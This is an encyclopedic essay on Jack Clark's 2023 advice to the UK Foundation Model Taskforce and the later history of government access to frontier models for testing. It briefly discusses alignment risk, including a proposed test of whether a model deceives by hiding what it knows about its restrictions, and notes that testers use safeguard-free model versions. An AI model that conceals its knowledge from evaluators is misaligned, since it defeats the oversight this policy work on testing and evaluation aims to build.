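# Jack Clark's 2023 essay on the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce

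## The taskforce and its unsettled mission in mid-2023

*What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* is an AI policy essay that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, published on 5 July 2023. The taskforce was a new British government body with £100 million in funding and a loosely defined mission. Clark advised it to concentrate on testing the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour their developers did not intend. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

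By 5 July, ministers had already decided a good deal about the taskforce, most of it in the previous six weeks. The essay's possible influence on the taskforce depends on what those decisions were.

A foundation model is an AI system that is trained on very large amounts of data, such as text or images, and can be used for many tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT and Google Bard were the usual examples in 2023. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time.

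### The announcement of April 2023

The UK government first announced the taskforce in March 2023, in an update of its foreign and security strategy. The taskforce's stated purpose was to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models", and the passage about it did not mention safety. The strategy allowed for Britain to own a technology, collaborate on it or just secure access to it, so "sovereign capability" did not have to mean a British-built model. Ministers left that choice open, and one of the taskforce's first jobs would be to come back to them with a clear mission.

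On 24 April, the UK government's press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* announced that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had committed an initial £100 million, on top of about £900 million already promised for computing. They modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had procured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. The new body would report directly to Sunak and Donelan.

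The plans announced for the taskforce mostly concerned growth and public services. It would invest in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", with the first public-service pilots expected within six months, and build "sovereign" capabilities that would benefit those services. The plans also covered safety, largely because businesses and the public would adopt systems they trusted. Donelan went further, saying that "the greatest capability we can develop" lay in safety and reliability, and that the taskforce would prioritise this. A reader could find support in the same two pages for a procurement fund, a national AI laboratory or a safety body.

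The taskforce also had no permanent leader. Ministers expected to name a chair later in the summer. Until then, Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's new agency for high-risk research, would advise them on setting up the taskforce. According to the minutes of the AI Council (2023) for 26 April, its day-to-day head was a civil servant, the head of digital regulation at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the taskforce.

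### The case for a national capability

The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that had advised the government since 2019, had been pressing for action before the taskforce existed. *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*, its draft memo from December 2022, makes the case most strongly. The Council argued that American and Chinese companies led the investment, and that the gap would widen if the government waited, because British start-ups and universities lacked the concentration of money, computing power and expertise that large language models needed. A country that fell behind would depend on overseas companies for public services and for security against hostile states, which could use language models to spread disinformation or to find and exploit flaws in software. The Council saw strategic value in "a national and sovereign LLM", which means building one.

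By the following spring the AI Council was asking for something broader. In its April briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), a subgroup under the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence listed seven functions that a national capability should serve. The first was "rigorous testing of the functionality and limitations of foundation models", and the others included economic growth, public-sector adoption and national security. An annex proposed an "AI proving ground" inspired by the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which the United States founded in 1915 and later made part of NASA. By the Second World War the committee's engineers and pilots were testing each new American aircraft in wind tunnels and in flight before deployment, but did not build them. A British proving ground would likewise test models that private companies had built.

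This is close to what Clark recommended in July, some three months after the Council wrote it down. But the Council mainly wanted to know whether models worked well enough for Britain to use, and to work with industry to fix them where they didn't, while Clark's first concern was danger.

*A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) made a more political case. Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, published the report through the Tony Blair Institute on 13 June, too late to have shaped the April announcement. They argued that competition pushed companies to put safety second, that the owners of advanced AI might become more powerful than states, and that a government could not regulate what it did not understand. They concluded that the state needed "sovereign, democratically controlled capability to balance private-sector power".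 They proposed a national laboratory, called Sentinel, to test the most capable models and develop ways of controlling them. The laboratory would study frontier AI without trying to advance it.

Blair and Hague proposed that the taskforce begin with an exploratory phase. Unlike the Vaccine Taskforce, it did not have one thing to buy, and they feared that setting a precise mission early would lock in the assumptions of the moment. Clark disagreed three weeks later, with a plan that specified even the number of engineers.

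The size of the budget also affected what "capability" could mean. Blair and Hague put £100 million at less than a tenth of Google DeepMind's annual spending. In evidence to a House of Lords inquiry in September, Ben Brooks of Stability AI estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had cost about $100 million to train and develop (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). On those numbers, building a single British rival to GPT-4 would have used most of the taskforce's money, while testing other developers' models would have cost far less.

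### The turn towards safety, May and June 2023

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement with the companies, lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats". In April ministers had talked about safety mostly as reliability, but this statement raised the possibility that AI might endanger humanity as a whole. The three executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce. The statement still linked that agreement to Sunak's hopes for better public services, and mentioned the taskforce's role in AI safety in a separate sentence.

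Some of the government's advisers disliked the direction. On 6 June Lawrence (2023) wrote to Chloe Smith, then the Technology Secretary, and warned her "against being drawn into simplistic narratives around existential threats". He wanted ministers to stay with legislation already under way, such as the Online Safety Bill, and with the plan they had published in March, under which existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields.

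Sunak, by contrast, announced during a trip to the United States that same week that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety (Alliance News, *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation*, 2023). On 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) presented the taskforce's £100 million as money for AI safety and said it was more than any other government was spending. Seven weeks earlier, the same sum had been for infrastructure and procurement. He also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", in part "to help build better evaluations".

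An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model prompts or tasks and score its outputs, for instance on whether they provide usable help with a cyberattack. The meaning of "access" was much less clear. Outsiders usually reach a model through an API, an interface that sends their prompts to the developer's computers and returns the answers, so the model never leaves the company. A developer can also hand over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which let the recipient run, alter and copy it without the developer's involvement. Sunak did not specify either kind of access. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) still described it as unclear what the companies had pledged to share, and whether they kept the promise was later disputed.

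On Sunday 18 June, ministers named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth was an investor and entrepreneur who had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. Safety research was now "a key focus" for the months before the summit, and ministers repeated the companies' promise of early access. Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups through his venture fund, according to Tech Monitor, and he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

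The same day, Hogarth asked on Twitter for AI specialists and safety researchers to help "build out state capacity in AI safety", and said there was £100 million to spend on it. State capacity is a government's own ability to do a job, in staff, skills and equipment. Hogarth told the Lords inquiry on 12 September that he had found only one researcher with a background in machine learning when he arrived at DSIT. He said the prime minister had told him to quickly build a research team that could help the government work out the right guardrails. He dated the start of his role to 11 weeks before the hearing, or late June. If he remembered correctly, the instruction to hire researchers came before Clark's essay. The Twitter appeal also came before the essay, and its date doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

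The reaction was mixed. In *What's the rush*, a blog post written the day after the appointment, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells asked how ministers had chosen the chair and why they had announced him on a Sunday. He also asked why they would steer £100 million towards safety while spending £31 million on an academic centre for ethical and trustworthy AI, since the two might overlap. Meanwhile, the AI Council was closing. Blair and Hague had called for its abolition on 13 June, and it met for the last time on 21 June (AI Council, 2023). At that meeting, members were asked where Britain should direct its AI safety research.

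Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had served on the Council and helped write its April briefing, described the change at a later session of the same Lords inquiry on 17 October (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She said ministers had created the taskforce to consider whether Britain should have its own large language models, and that it had since "very much gone off on safety". She thought the new work was good but narrow. Hall had lost her own advisory role in the reorganisation, which is a reason for some caution, but the March strategy supports her account of the original purpose. She also dated the shift to March, which fits the government's own announcements less well. They put growth and sovereignty first until late April, and the money was not dedicated to safety until June.

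When Clark published his essay, the government had a safety mission, a chair who wanted technical staff, and a promise of access, with evaluations as one stated purpose. It had not said publicly which dangers to test for, what form the access should take, or what the taskforce should not do.

### Clark and the proposal of 2021

Clark had been policy director at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic. He wrote *Import AI*, a weekly newsletter on AI research, and co-chaired the AI Index, Stanford University's regular survey of the field. He wrote the essay while on paternity leave and warned that it might not match Anthropic's institutional views, but he was still advising a government on how to examine his own company, one of the three that had promised the government access.

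Clark posted the essay on his website on 5 July and linked to it five days later in issue 334 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He called it an experiment in being more opinionated and specific than most policy writing, and hoped that people who disagreed would publish their own plans. He explained that he normally wrote either in very general terms in public or in close detail in private memos for Anthropic and people in policy. Those memos make the essay's influence harder to establish, because an official who took up one of Clark's ideas in 2023 might have got it from a memo instead.

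The core idea also predated the taskforce. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Clark had urged governments to build their own means of measuring and monitoring AI. Whittlestone was then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which announced the paper on 31 August 2021. They used "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system performs a task or whether it treats groups of people fairly. Monitoring meant repeating the measurement over time so that officials would notice changes.

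Whittlestone and Clark used face recognition as an example. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial computer-vision systems performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. The next year the American standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and also found significant disparities between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to make such occasional audits continuous. They thought governments should do much of this work themselves, so that the findings would fit the decisions officials had to make and the work would train public servants who understood the technology. Otherwise, they predicted, the gap between what companies and governments knew would grow, and private money would fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests. They also saw a risk in their own proposal, that a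 government might set up a measurement body with no connection to the people who make policy.

Two people they thanked for comments on drafts later had close ties to the taskforce. Tabitha Goldstaub chaired the AI Council, and Matt Clifford became the taskforce's interim adviser in April 2023. Clifford had also interviewed both authors on his podcast about the paper. So at least one person who helped set up the taskforce knew the argument for government testing well before Clark's essay, though there is no evidence of what he did with it.

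Whittlestone also gave Clark feedback on the 2023 essay. The essay and the 2021 paper both reflect a belief that governments need their own technical skills, but they differ on access. In a footnote to the paper, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments "would not seek to get privileged access to corporate information" beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. They allowed for some confidential exchanges about security threats, but they were thinking of testing products already on sale. In 2023 Clark wanted government experts to be able to examine a model before its release.

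## What the essay told the taskforce to do

Clark graded the taskforce's possible tasks from P0 to P3, a scale software teams use. A P0 task is one without which "you're not going to do anything useful". P1 tasks are high priorities, P2 tasks deserve some resources even though other organisations might do them as well, and P3 tasks are "nice to haves". Clark wanted the taskforce to be able to evaluate frontier models well before it took on most other work.

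### Access and evaluation

Clark gave only one task the top priority, P0. The taskforce had to be able to sample from any foundation model. Sampling means giving a model prompts and collecting its outputs, either through an API or by running the weights directly. He had three uses in mind. Officials could prompt models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to check the companies' claims about them. They could run openly available models, such as Meta's LLaMA, on their own computers to see whether people could seriously misuse them. Government experts could also test a new model before its developer released it, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

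Clark advised the taskforce to do this work in the simplest way that was effective. He thought an API would be enough for about 90% of it, and that the taskforce should use model weights only where no API existed, as with LLaMA, whose weights had leaked from Meta that spring.

Clark imagined a government that would let a company release a model only if government experts could examine it first. He did not explain where the government would get the power to require this. In July 2023, ministers had only a promise of access from three companies.

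Clark put the evaluations themselves at P1 and said they should cover misuse risk and alignment risk. Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model to do serious harm. Alignment risk is the risk that the model itself acts against the intentions of its developers or users.

On misuse, Clark wanted the taskforce to favour questions that a government could judge better than a company could, for instance by checking a model's answers against classified information. A developer can find out whether its model gives detailed answers about pathogens, but it may not know which details would help an attacker. Anthropic later adopted the same division of labour in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), saying that businesses and universities could develop the vast majority of tests, while only certain governments could run those that involved classified capabilities.

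Clark was much less sure what to test for on alignment, because the field was changing so fast. His one example was a deception test of whether a model hides what it knows about the restrictions around it, and he said this might turn out to be "wrong/dumb". He accepted that it sounded like science fiction. Even an official who doubted existential risk could accept his argument that enough people were working on such problems for the government to treat them as legitimate until someone showed otherwise, and that the taskforce's results would help settle how real misalignment was.

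Clark also warned that evaluations were hard, comparing the work to a scene in *The Simpsons* in which a character keeps stepping on rakes that hit him in the face. He said that the software was bad or undocumented, that evaluations were easy to use wrongly, and that new ones were expensive to develop. *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), which his company, Anthropic, had sent to an American government agency a month earlier, gave some examples. Seven PhD students and a professor had needed six months to build BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, and each developer had to write its own software for the test because nobody had published a working version. A test of toxic language relied on an automatic classifier that sometimes flagged harmless African American vernacular as toxic.

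Clark wrote that policymakers did not know how hard it was to evaluate AI models. In hundreds of conversations, he had met officials who assumed that someone already had a well-developed set of tests for fairness, or that checking a model for biological risk was easy. He thought it would be useful even if the taskforce tried hard to run evaluations and struggled, because the government would learn from its own staff how little anyone could yet measure.

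### The lower priorities

Clark explained for each P2 task why he had not ranked it higher. One task was to study the effects of models on society, from biased outputs to ChatGPT's damage to homework as a teaching method. He suggested combining the many existing bias tests into one suite and running it on both commercial and open models, to learn which tests worked and whether policymakers could turn any of them into standards. But Stanford University, the Partnership on AI and companies such as Hugging Face already did this kind of research, and he saw no special advantage for a British taskforce. Still, he thought a body devoted to finding harms in models would miss an opportunity if it never studied how those harms might spread.

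Another P2 task was to develop a better science of evaluation, meaning an understanding of what makes some tests reliable and others misleading. This work depended almost entirely on the P0 and P1 work. Clark suspected that outside scientists might do it better, in which case the taskforce could help most by running many evaluations and publishing the results.

Clark was harsher about his own suggestion of a short "state of the field" report every six months. Such surveys already existed, including his own AI Index and Hogarth's *State of AI*. He thought that too many policy organisations spent too much time "producing paper", and he called such analysis potentially "potemkin policy work" because it feels like policy to the people who do it but has little effect on anyone else. He would accept the report only if it took few resources and didn't detract from the main task.

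The last P2 task was to develop ideas for regulation. A body that could measure the properties it cared about would be better able to suggest rules about them. But Clark warned that proposing regulations is "one good way to make a ton of enemies" inside a government, where departments compete for influence. The prime minister's backing might protect the taskforce, but Clark did not know how likely that was.

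The essay ranked grants to outside researchers last, at P3. Grants are easy to give and make the giver feel effective, but Clark thought they could also be a "spectacular waste of time and money". He wanted the taskforce to learn where the gaps were before paying others to fill them.

### Staff and equipment

The staffing list adds up to between 15 and 20 people.

| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Engineers to build the software for running and prompting models | 3 |
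| Engineers to set up and maintain the computing cluster | 2 |
| Engineer in charge of the collection of evaluations | 1 |
| Researchers, engineers and subject experts to build evaluations | 5–10 |
| Technical project managers | 2 |
| Communications professional | 1 |
| Full-time leader | 1 |

At least 11 of the people on Clark's list would build or run technical systems. Clark believed that government taskforces were usually far less technical, and that as a result they were either persuaded by people from industry who understood the technology or wrote documents too general for anyone to apply. He admitted that he might have made his team too technical. The list has no separate post for a lawyer or a security specialist, although the plan involved classified information and unreleased models.

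The few non-technical posts are important because nothing in the plan obliged a company or a minister to act on a test result. The taskforce would have to persuade them to tie their decisions to evaluations. Clark therefore asked for excellent public messaging and a charismatic leader who could maintain relations with AI companies. He also wanted political skill, because he expected companies to lobby the taskforce and try to capture it.

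Clark told the taskforce not to acquire the ability to train models. Training costs far more than running a finished model, and much of the knowledge required is barely documented. In effect, he also answered the open question of whether Britain should build its own model, though he did not present his advice that way. He recommended renting computing power from commercial cloud providers because he thought government supercomputers and data centres would be slow and hard to work with.

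Clark did not estimate what his recommendations would cost. Even at £200,000 a year each, 20 people would cost £4 million a year, a small part of a £100 million budget, though computing would add to that.

### Why governments should do the testing

Clark ended with his political reasons. He thought governments had "a very limited period of time" to develop the regulatory capacity that would give them leverage over AI companies. If they did nothing, he expected mass regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules or the regulator to suit themselves. He wrote that companies would "wirehead" governments, an AI research term for tampering with the signal a system uses to judge its own success. A government that cannot test a model has to judge the developer by information the developer supplies. The outcome would be "a quiet and dull transfer of power" over what might be the world's most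 important technology.

As an alternative, Clark proposed a "public option" for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The phrase comes from American health policy, where it refers to a government insurance plan that competes with private ones. Clark wanted the public, universities and governments to have more say over how companies deploy AI, but he said explicitly that he did not mean AI run by the state. He said the idea might be naive. The first step was to enable governments to understand frontier models and run credible tests of their own.

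He made the same case to a larger audience thirteen days later, on 18 July, at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, which Britain had convened. In the record of the debate, *9381st meeting* (2023), Clark urges governments to "develop State capacity", a phrase he had not used in the essay. He asked the delegates to think of AI as a kind of human labour that is sold at the speed of a computer and gets cheaper and better every year. He said that a narrow group of actors, companies, was producing this labour, and that whoever sells a substitute for human work gains political influence. He also argued for testing more strongly than he had in the essay, saying that any failed approach to regulation would start with "grand policy ideas" unsupported by effective measurement.

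Clark posted the text of the speech on his website as *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, and added a preface about why capture worried him so much. He wrote that if someone fully solved AI safety but left power over AI concentrated in a few hands, society might become so unstable that the safety would matter little. Testing for dangerous capabilities addresses the concentration of power only indirectly. An official who knows exactly what a model can do is harder to mislead, but the company still owns the model and decides when to sell it. Clark called testing the first step and did not describe the later ones.

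### Conjecture's rival plan

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed a far more demanding plan than Clark's in *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, published on 21 July 2023. The paper linked to Clark's essay as another proposal.

Conjecture wanted the taskforce to say publicly that evaluations could not certify a model as safe. Testers prompt a model in many ways and record what it does, so they find only the abilities their prompts happen to bring out, and they cannot know how many they have missed. Evaluations can therefore prove that a model can do something dangerous, but not that it can't.

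Clark could have agreed with most of this, since he had himself called evaluation "poorly understood". Anthropic had also conceded in June that a model may still have dangerous information even if expert attackers fail to get it out. But the objection weakens one part of his plan. If the government lets a company release a model once government experts have examined it, the public will take the release as a sign that the model is safe, whatever the experts think of their tests.

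Conjecture also objected that evaluations would be "a policy measure with no teeth" if nobody could stop a training run when a model failed. A developer banned from releasing a finished model could still use it internally or deploy it in another country, and an employee could leak it or an adversary could steal it. Conjecture therefore wanted evaluations at intervals during training, with the run continuing only if the model passed.

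The rest of the plan would have turned the taskforce into a regulator. It would audit companies' development practices and training plans, and have a legal power to request that a training run stop. Companies operating in the UK would register large runs in advance. Conjecture proposed two thresholds for the total number of calculations used to train a model. Above the lower one, companies would face close monitoring and regular audits. Runs above the higher one would be illegal until someone produced a credible plan for predicting and controlling what such models could do.

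Clark did not reply to Conjecture, but his essay suggests an answer. Officials can only enforce a rule if they can measure whether a model meets it, and in 2023 there were hardly any tests for doing so. A compute threshold partly avoids this problem, since anyone with access to a company's records can count calculations without knowing what the model can do. But the count is only a rough guide to danger. Someone still has to decide where to set the threshold, and Conjecture expected to move its thresholds as evidence and algorithms changed. Much of that evidence would have to come from evaluations.

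The second part of the answer is political. The taskforce would have been a new body with one machine-learning researcher, as Hogarth remembered the department when he arrived, asking at the outset for power to halt the work of some of the world's richest companies. Clark's warning about enemies applies quite strongly to such a request. But the warning is a judgement about tactics, and his employer, Anthropic, had taken a different approach in the United States, where in June it asked officials to require advance registration of large training runs and outside testing of advanced models before release. Clark's advice to the UK was milder, perhaps because the taskforce had no power to regulate.

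Later events partly support both sides. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the decision not to press for detailed safety legislation in 2023 and 2024. He argued that nobody had known what form the dangers would take, so early laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Under Anthropic's own voluntary rules, he said, requirements that turned out to matter little could consume most of the effort. But he now considered the risks clear enough for binding regulation. In a framework published alongside his essay, Anthropic (2026) proposed mandatory independent evaluation for large developers whose models take more than 10^25 calculations to train, and set out ways for a government agency to block the release of dangerous models.

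Anthropic's proposal includes much of what Conjecture had asked for three years earlier, including a compute threshold. The main difference is that Anthropic's proposed powers apply to deployment and would not stop a training run. Spending those years learning to measure models made sense if the danger lies mostly in what people do with a released model, but if a sufficiently capable model is dangerous as soon as it exists, those years were spent building what Conjecture wanted to prevent.

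Clark has kept to the order of work he set out in 2023. *Import AI 446* (Clark, 2026) called measurement "a basic prerequisite" for most forms of AI governance. Three months later, *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026) endorsed the Institute for Law & AI's proposal that governments avoid overregulation for now while rapidly building the institutions they might need in a crisis. The proposal included more money for the British institute that grew out of the taskforce.

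### Advice from a company to be tested

Clark's job gave readers a reason to be suspicious, and his disclaimer about paternity leave did not remove it. The UK government had Hogarth sell his holdings and promised to check his interests regularly as the taskforce's work developed. Nobody required anything similar of Clark, because he held no public post.

Several of Clark's recommendations suited Anthropic. A taskforce that could not train models would never compete with the company, and one that put regulation at P2 would not restrict it soon. His main examples of models for the government to load onto its own computers were open ones, which Anthropic did not make. Anthropic admitted in a 2024 policy post that it was "not an impartial actor" on open models, because it mainly developed proprietary systems.

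Other parts of the essay are harder to explain by self-interest. Clark named Anthropic among the companies whose claims officials should check, and warned the taskforce that firms like his would try to capture it. The AI Council and Blair and Hague had recommended government testing before he did. Anthropic also later supported a power to block releases, which is some evidence that it didn't only want to avoid regulation. That evidence is not decisive, because a rich company can often bear the cost of rules more easily than its smaller rivals.

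In August, Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 337* that he was "made uneasy" by his own influence. He was unsure whether a few large companies or many smaller ones should develop AI, and he noticed that people who were very confident about the dangers tended to become comfortable with authoritarian policies. These doubts help to explain why he asked for a small team of testers and not a regulator with power to halt training. It is still unclear whether his preference for APIs was neutral advice. An API is usually the simplest way to test a model, as he said, but it also lets the company control which version the government sees.

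## Getting access to the models

By July 2023 three companies had promised the government early access to their models, and Clark was telling it that nothing useful would happen without access. Over the next three years the institute became able to test models in ways ordinary customers could not. It never gained a right to do this, and in the autumn of 2026 it briefly lost part of its access because of a decision in Washington.

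### What the companies agreed at Bletchley Park

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to discuss testing. According to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called the result "a historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models before and after release. He said companies had until then been left to "mark their own homework".

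The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), was much weaker. In this statement by the British chair of the session, the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests and accepted that testing should happen both before and after deployment. Access was voluntary, and no company committed to handing over a model. The statement did not specify how long before a release testers would get a model, whether they would use an API or the weights, or what would happen if they found something dangerous.

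In a sentence that became more important later, the statement said governments recognised their growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments "as appropriate". Since American companies developed most of the leading models, this gave the US government the main role in overseeing their testing. The statement gave Britain no claim to test American models itself, though it said that countries where a model is deployed kept their responsibility to protect their citizens, and that governments planned to share test results with them where they could do so securely.

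Few people had reason to worry about that in 2023. Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, promised that a new American institute would work "in lockstep" with the British one. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said at the summit that companies' voluntary commitments would "not be meaningful without more accountability".

### The missing tests of 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not given the institute their models before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the findings in its newsletter. Only London-based Google DeepMind had provided pre-deployment access. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter described as the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it first.

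Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing "is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." Anthropic was working with the institute at the time on how to do such tests, and Clark had warned in 2023 that evaluations were much harder than officials assumed. In that context, the remark seems less like a retreat from his essay, which had imagined official tests as a condition of release. Anthropic's 2024 post on third-party testing had also proposed an initial period of practice runs to find out whether the tests worked and whether companies could feasibly carry them out.

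Still, difficulty is only part of the explanation, because Google DeepMind had managed to give the institute some access. People at the companies gave Politico other reasons, including the risks of leaking trade secrets and of tests delaying a release. Meta's spokesperson argued that the company was American and should only have to comply with American regulations.

It was also unclear whether anyone had broken a promise. In the comments on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, one reader suspected that no firm commitment had ever existed and that the story had grown out of the vague statement from Bletchley. Another replied that the companies had not denied making a commitment when Politico asked, which suggested some kind of verbal agreement. The published terms support the first reader, since they contained nothing specific enough to break. But the companies had not done what Sunak told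 the public they would.

### Access improves

This changed within a few months. In June 2024, Anthropic gave the UK institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the end of the year.

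The UK government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, and the institute extended its partnership with Google DeepMind that December. These documents covered much more than testing, including the use of AI in public services, and created no legal duty to submit a model.

By 2026 the institute also had deeper access than an ordinary API account gives. In tests it reported that August, it used a version of Claude Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Such safeguards make a model refuse or block certain requests, so testers need a version without them to find out what the model could do for an attacker who got past them. For a closed model, only the developer can supply that version.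 The usefulness of an API, which Clark thought enough for most tests, therefore depends on which version of the model it provides.

Voluntary commitments continued to cause disputes. At a 2024 summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking that promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025). The complaint was about publication rather than access, on which Google DeepMind had been the most cooperative company a year earlier.

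Anthropic's public support for government testing did not weaken during these years. At Bletchley, Amodei said that governments' capacity to "measure and monitor" models was critical to managing their risks. In January 2024, Clark asked for "ample funding" for the American institute and the US standards agency, according to Axios (2024). By June 2026, Anthropic supported mandatory independent evaluation.

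### Mythos 5.1 and the White House

In June 2026 the Trump administration showed that the American government could cut off foreign access to a model entirely when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. According to British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, an essay about a later government body with a similar name, the controls restricted British access for three weeks. Anthropic withdrew the models from all its users, including Americans.

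Anthropic launched the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the model had relaxed safeguards and that only approved partners could use it. The company gave it to American testing organisations but not to the British institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, which is true only if Claude 3 is left out.

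The institute still had access to at least one American developer. In the same week it tested OpenAI's new Astra model, whose cybersecurity capability OpenAI rated as "critical". Anthropic said it was working with the US government to offer Mythos 5.1 to more American and foreign partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still collaborating closely with Anthropic.

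The press first described this as Anthropic's own decision. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico revealed that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them.

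According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official explained, "Because they're American companies," and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

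The security argument has some merit. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is especially dangerous before defenders have had time to fix them, and each additional organisation that holds the model is another place it could leak from. But while the argument helps explain why American agencies wanted to test early, it explains less well why a close ally's testers had to wait until the Americans had finished.

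Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, publicly acknowledged that it did not have Anthropic's model, while Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, privately lobbied the Trump administration. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that the institute would again have access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). The administration and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the change (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

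The reversal came 17 days after Politico revealed the request, but by then Mythos 5.1 had been in use for almost six weeks. It is not clear when the White House first made the request, or how strongly. Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing models and that this led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Stan described a request, and reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. If it was a request, the companies could have refused, though the June controls had given Anthropic a good reason not to.

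### A veto the essay did not consider

The institute therefore depends on companies being willing to share their models and on the US government letting them, neither of which Britain controls. The reversal in October removed the American objection but did not oblige any company to submit anything.

Clark's essay dealt only with the companies and did not consider that a foreign government might tell a willing company to withhold a model. When Clark mentioned other governments, he treated Britain's position as an advantage, calling the country a natural "bridge" between the United States and the European Union. This was reasonable in 2023, when the American administration was about to set up a partner institute. Meta's remark in 2024 about following only American regulations was an early sign of the problem, although the objection then came from a company rather than a government.

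The lack of a veto also affects Clark's advice about APIs. Once a model like Claude Opus 5.5 is on general sale, the institute can test it through an ordinary API, even if it is too late to influence the release. The institute could not do that with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to selected American organisations. The models that worry governments most may be the ones companies release this way.

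### Legal powers or goodwill

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, pointed out in November that the institute still had no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change this. The case for such a power rests largely on what happened in 2024, when the Center for AI Safety argued that developers in a race will not keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests, so governments should make the commitments binding. Parliament could, for example, make testing by the institute a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain, which would turn the conditional release that Clark imagined into law.

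A law of this kind would be less useful against an American veto. Britain cannot make an American company export a model against the US government's orders. A condition on British sales also would not have affected Mythos 5.1 in September, since Anthropic was not offering it in Britain. The law could make a difference when the US government only asks a company not to export a model, because a company that stood to lose its British customers would have a reason to refuse or to press the White House to drop the request.

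Sunak gave the best-known argument for waiting in a speech on 26 October 2023. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how it could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand", as quoted in IT Pro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses*. That argument is weaker after three years of testing that was meant to provide this understanding.

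A better argument for voluntary cooperation is that it can give testers better access. Anthropic let the institute test Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, and a company's engineers can help testers in ways that would be hard to specify in a statute. A company that resented a legal order might supply only what the order required. Legislation could require more, but Parliament would have to update the requirements as the models changed.

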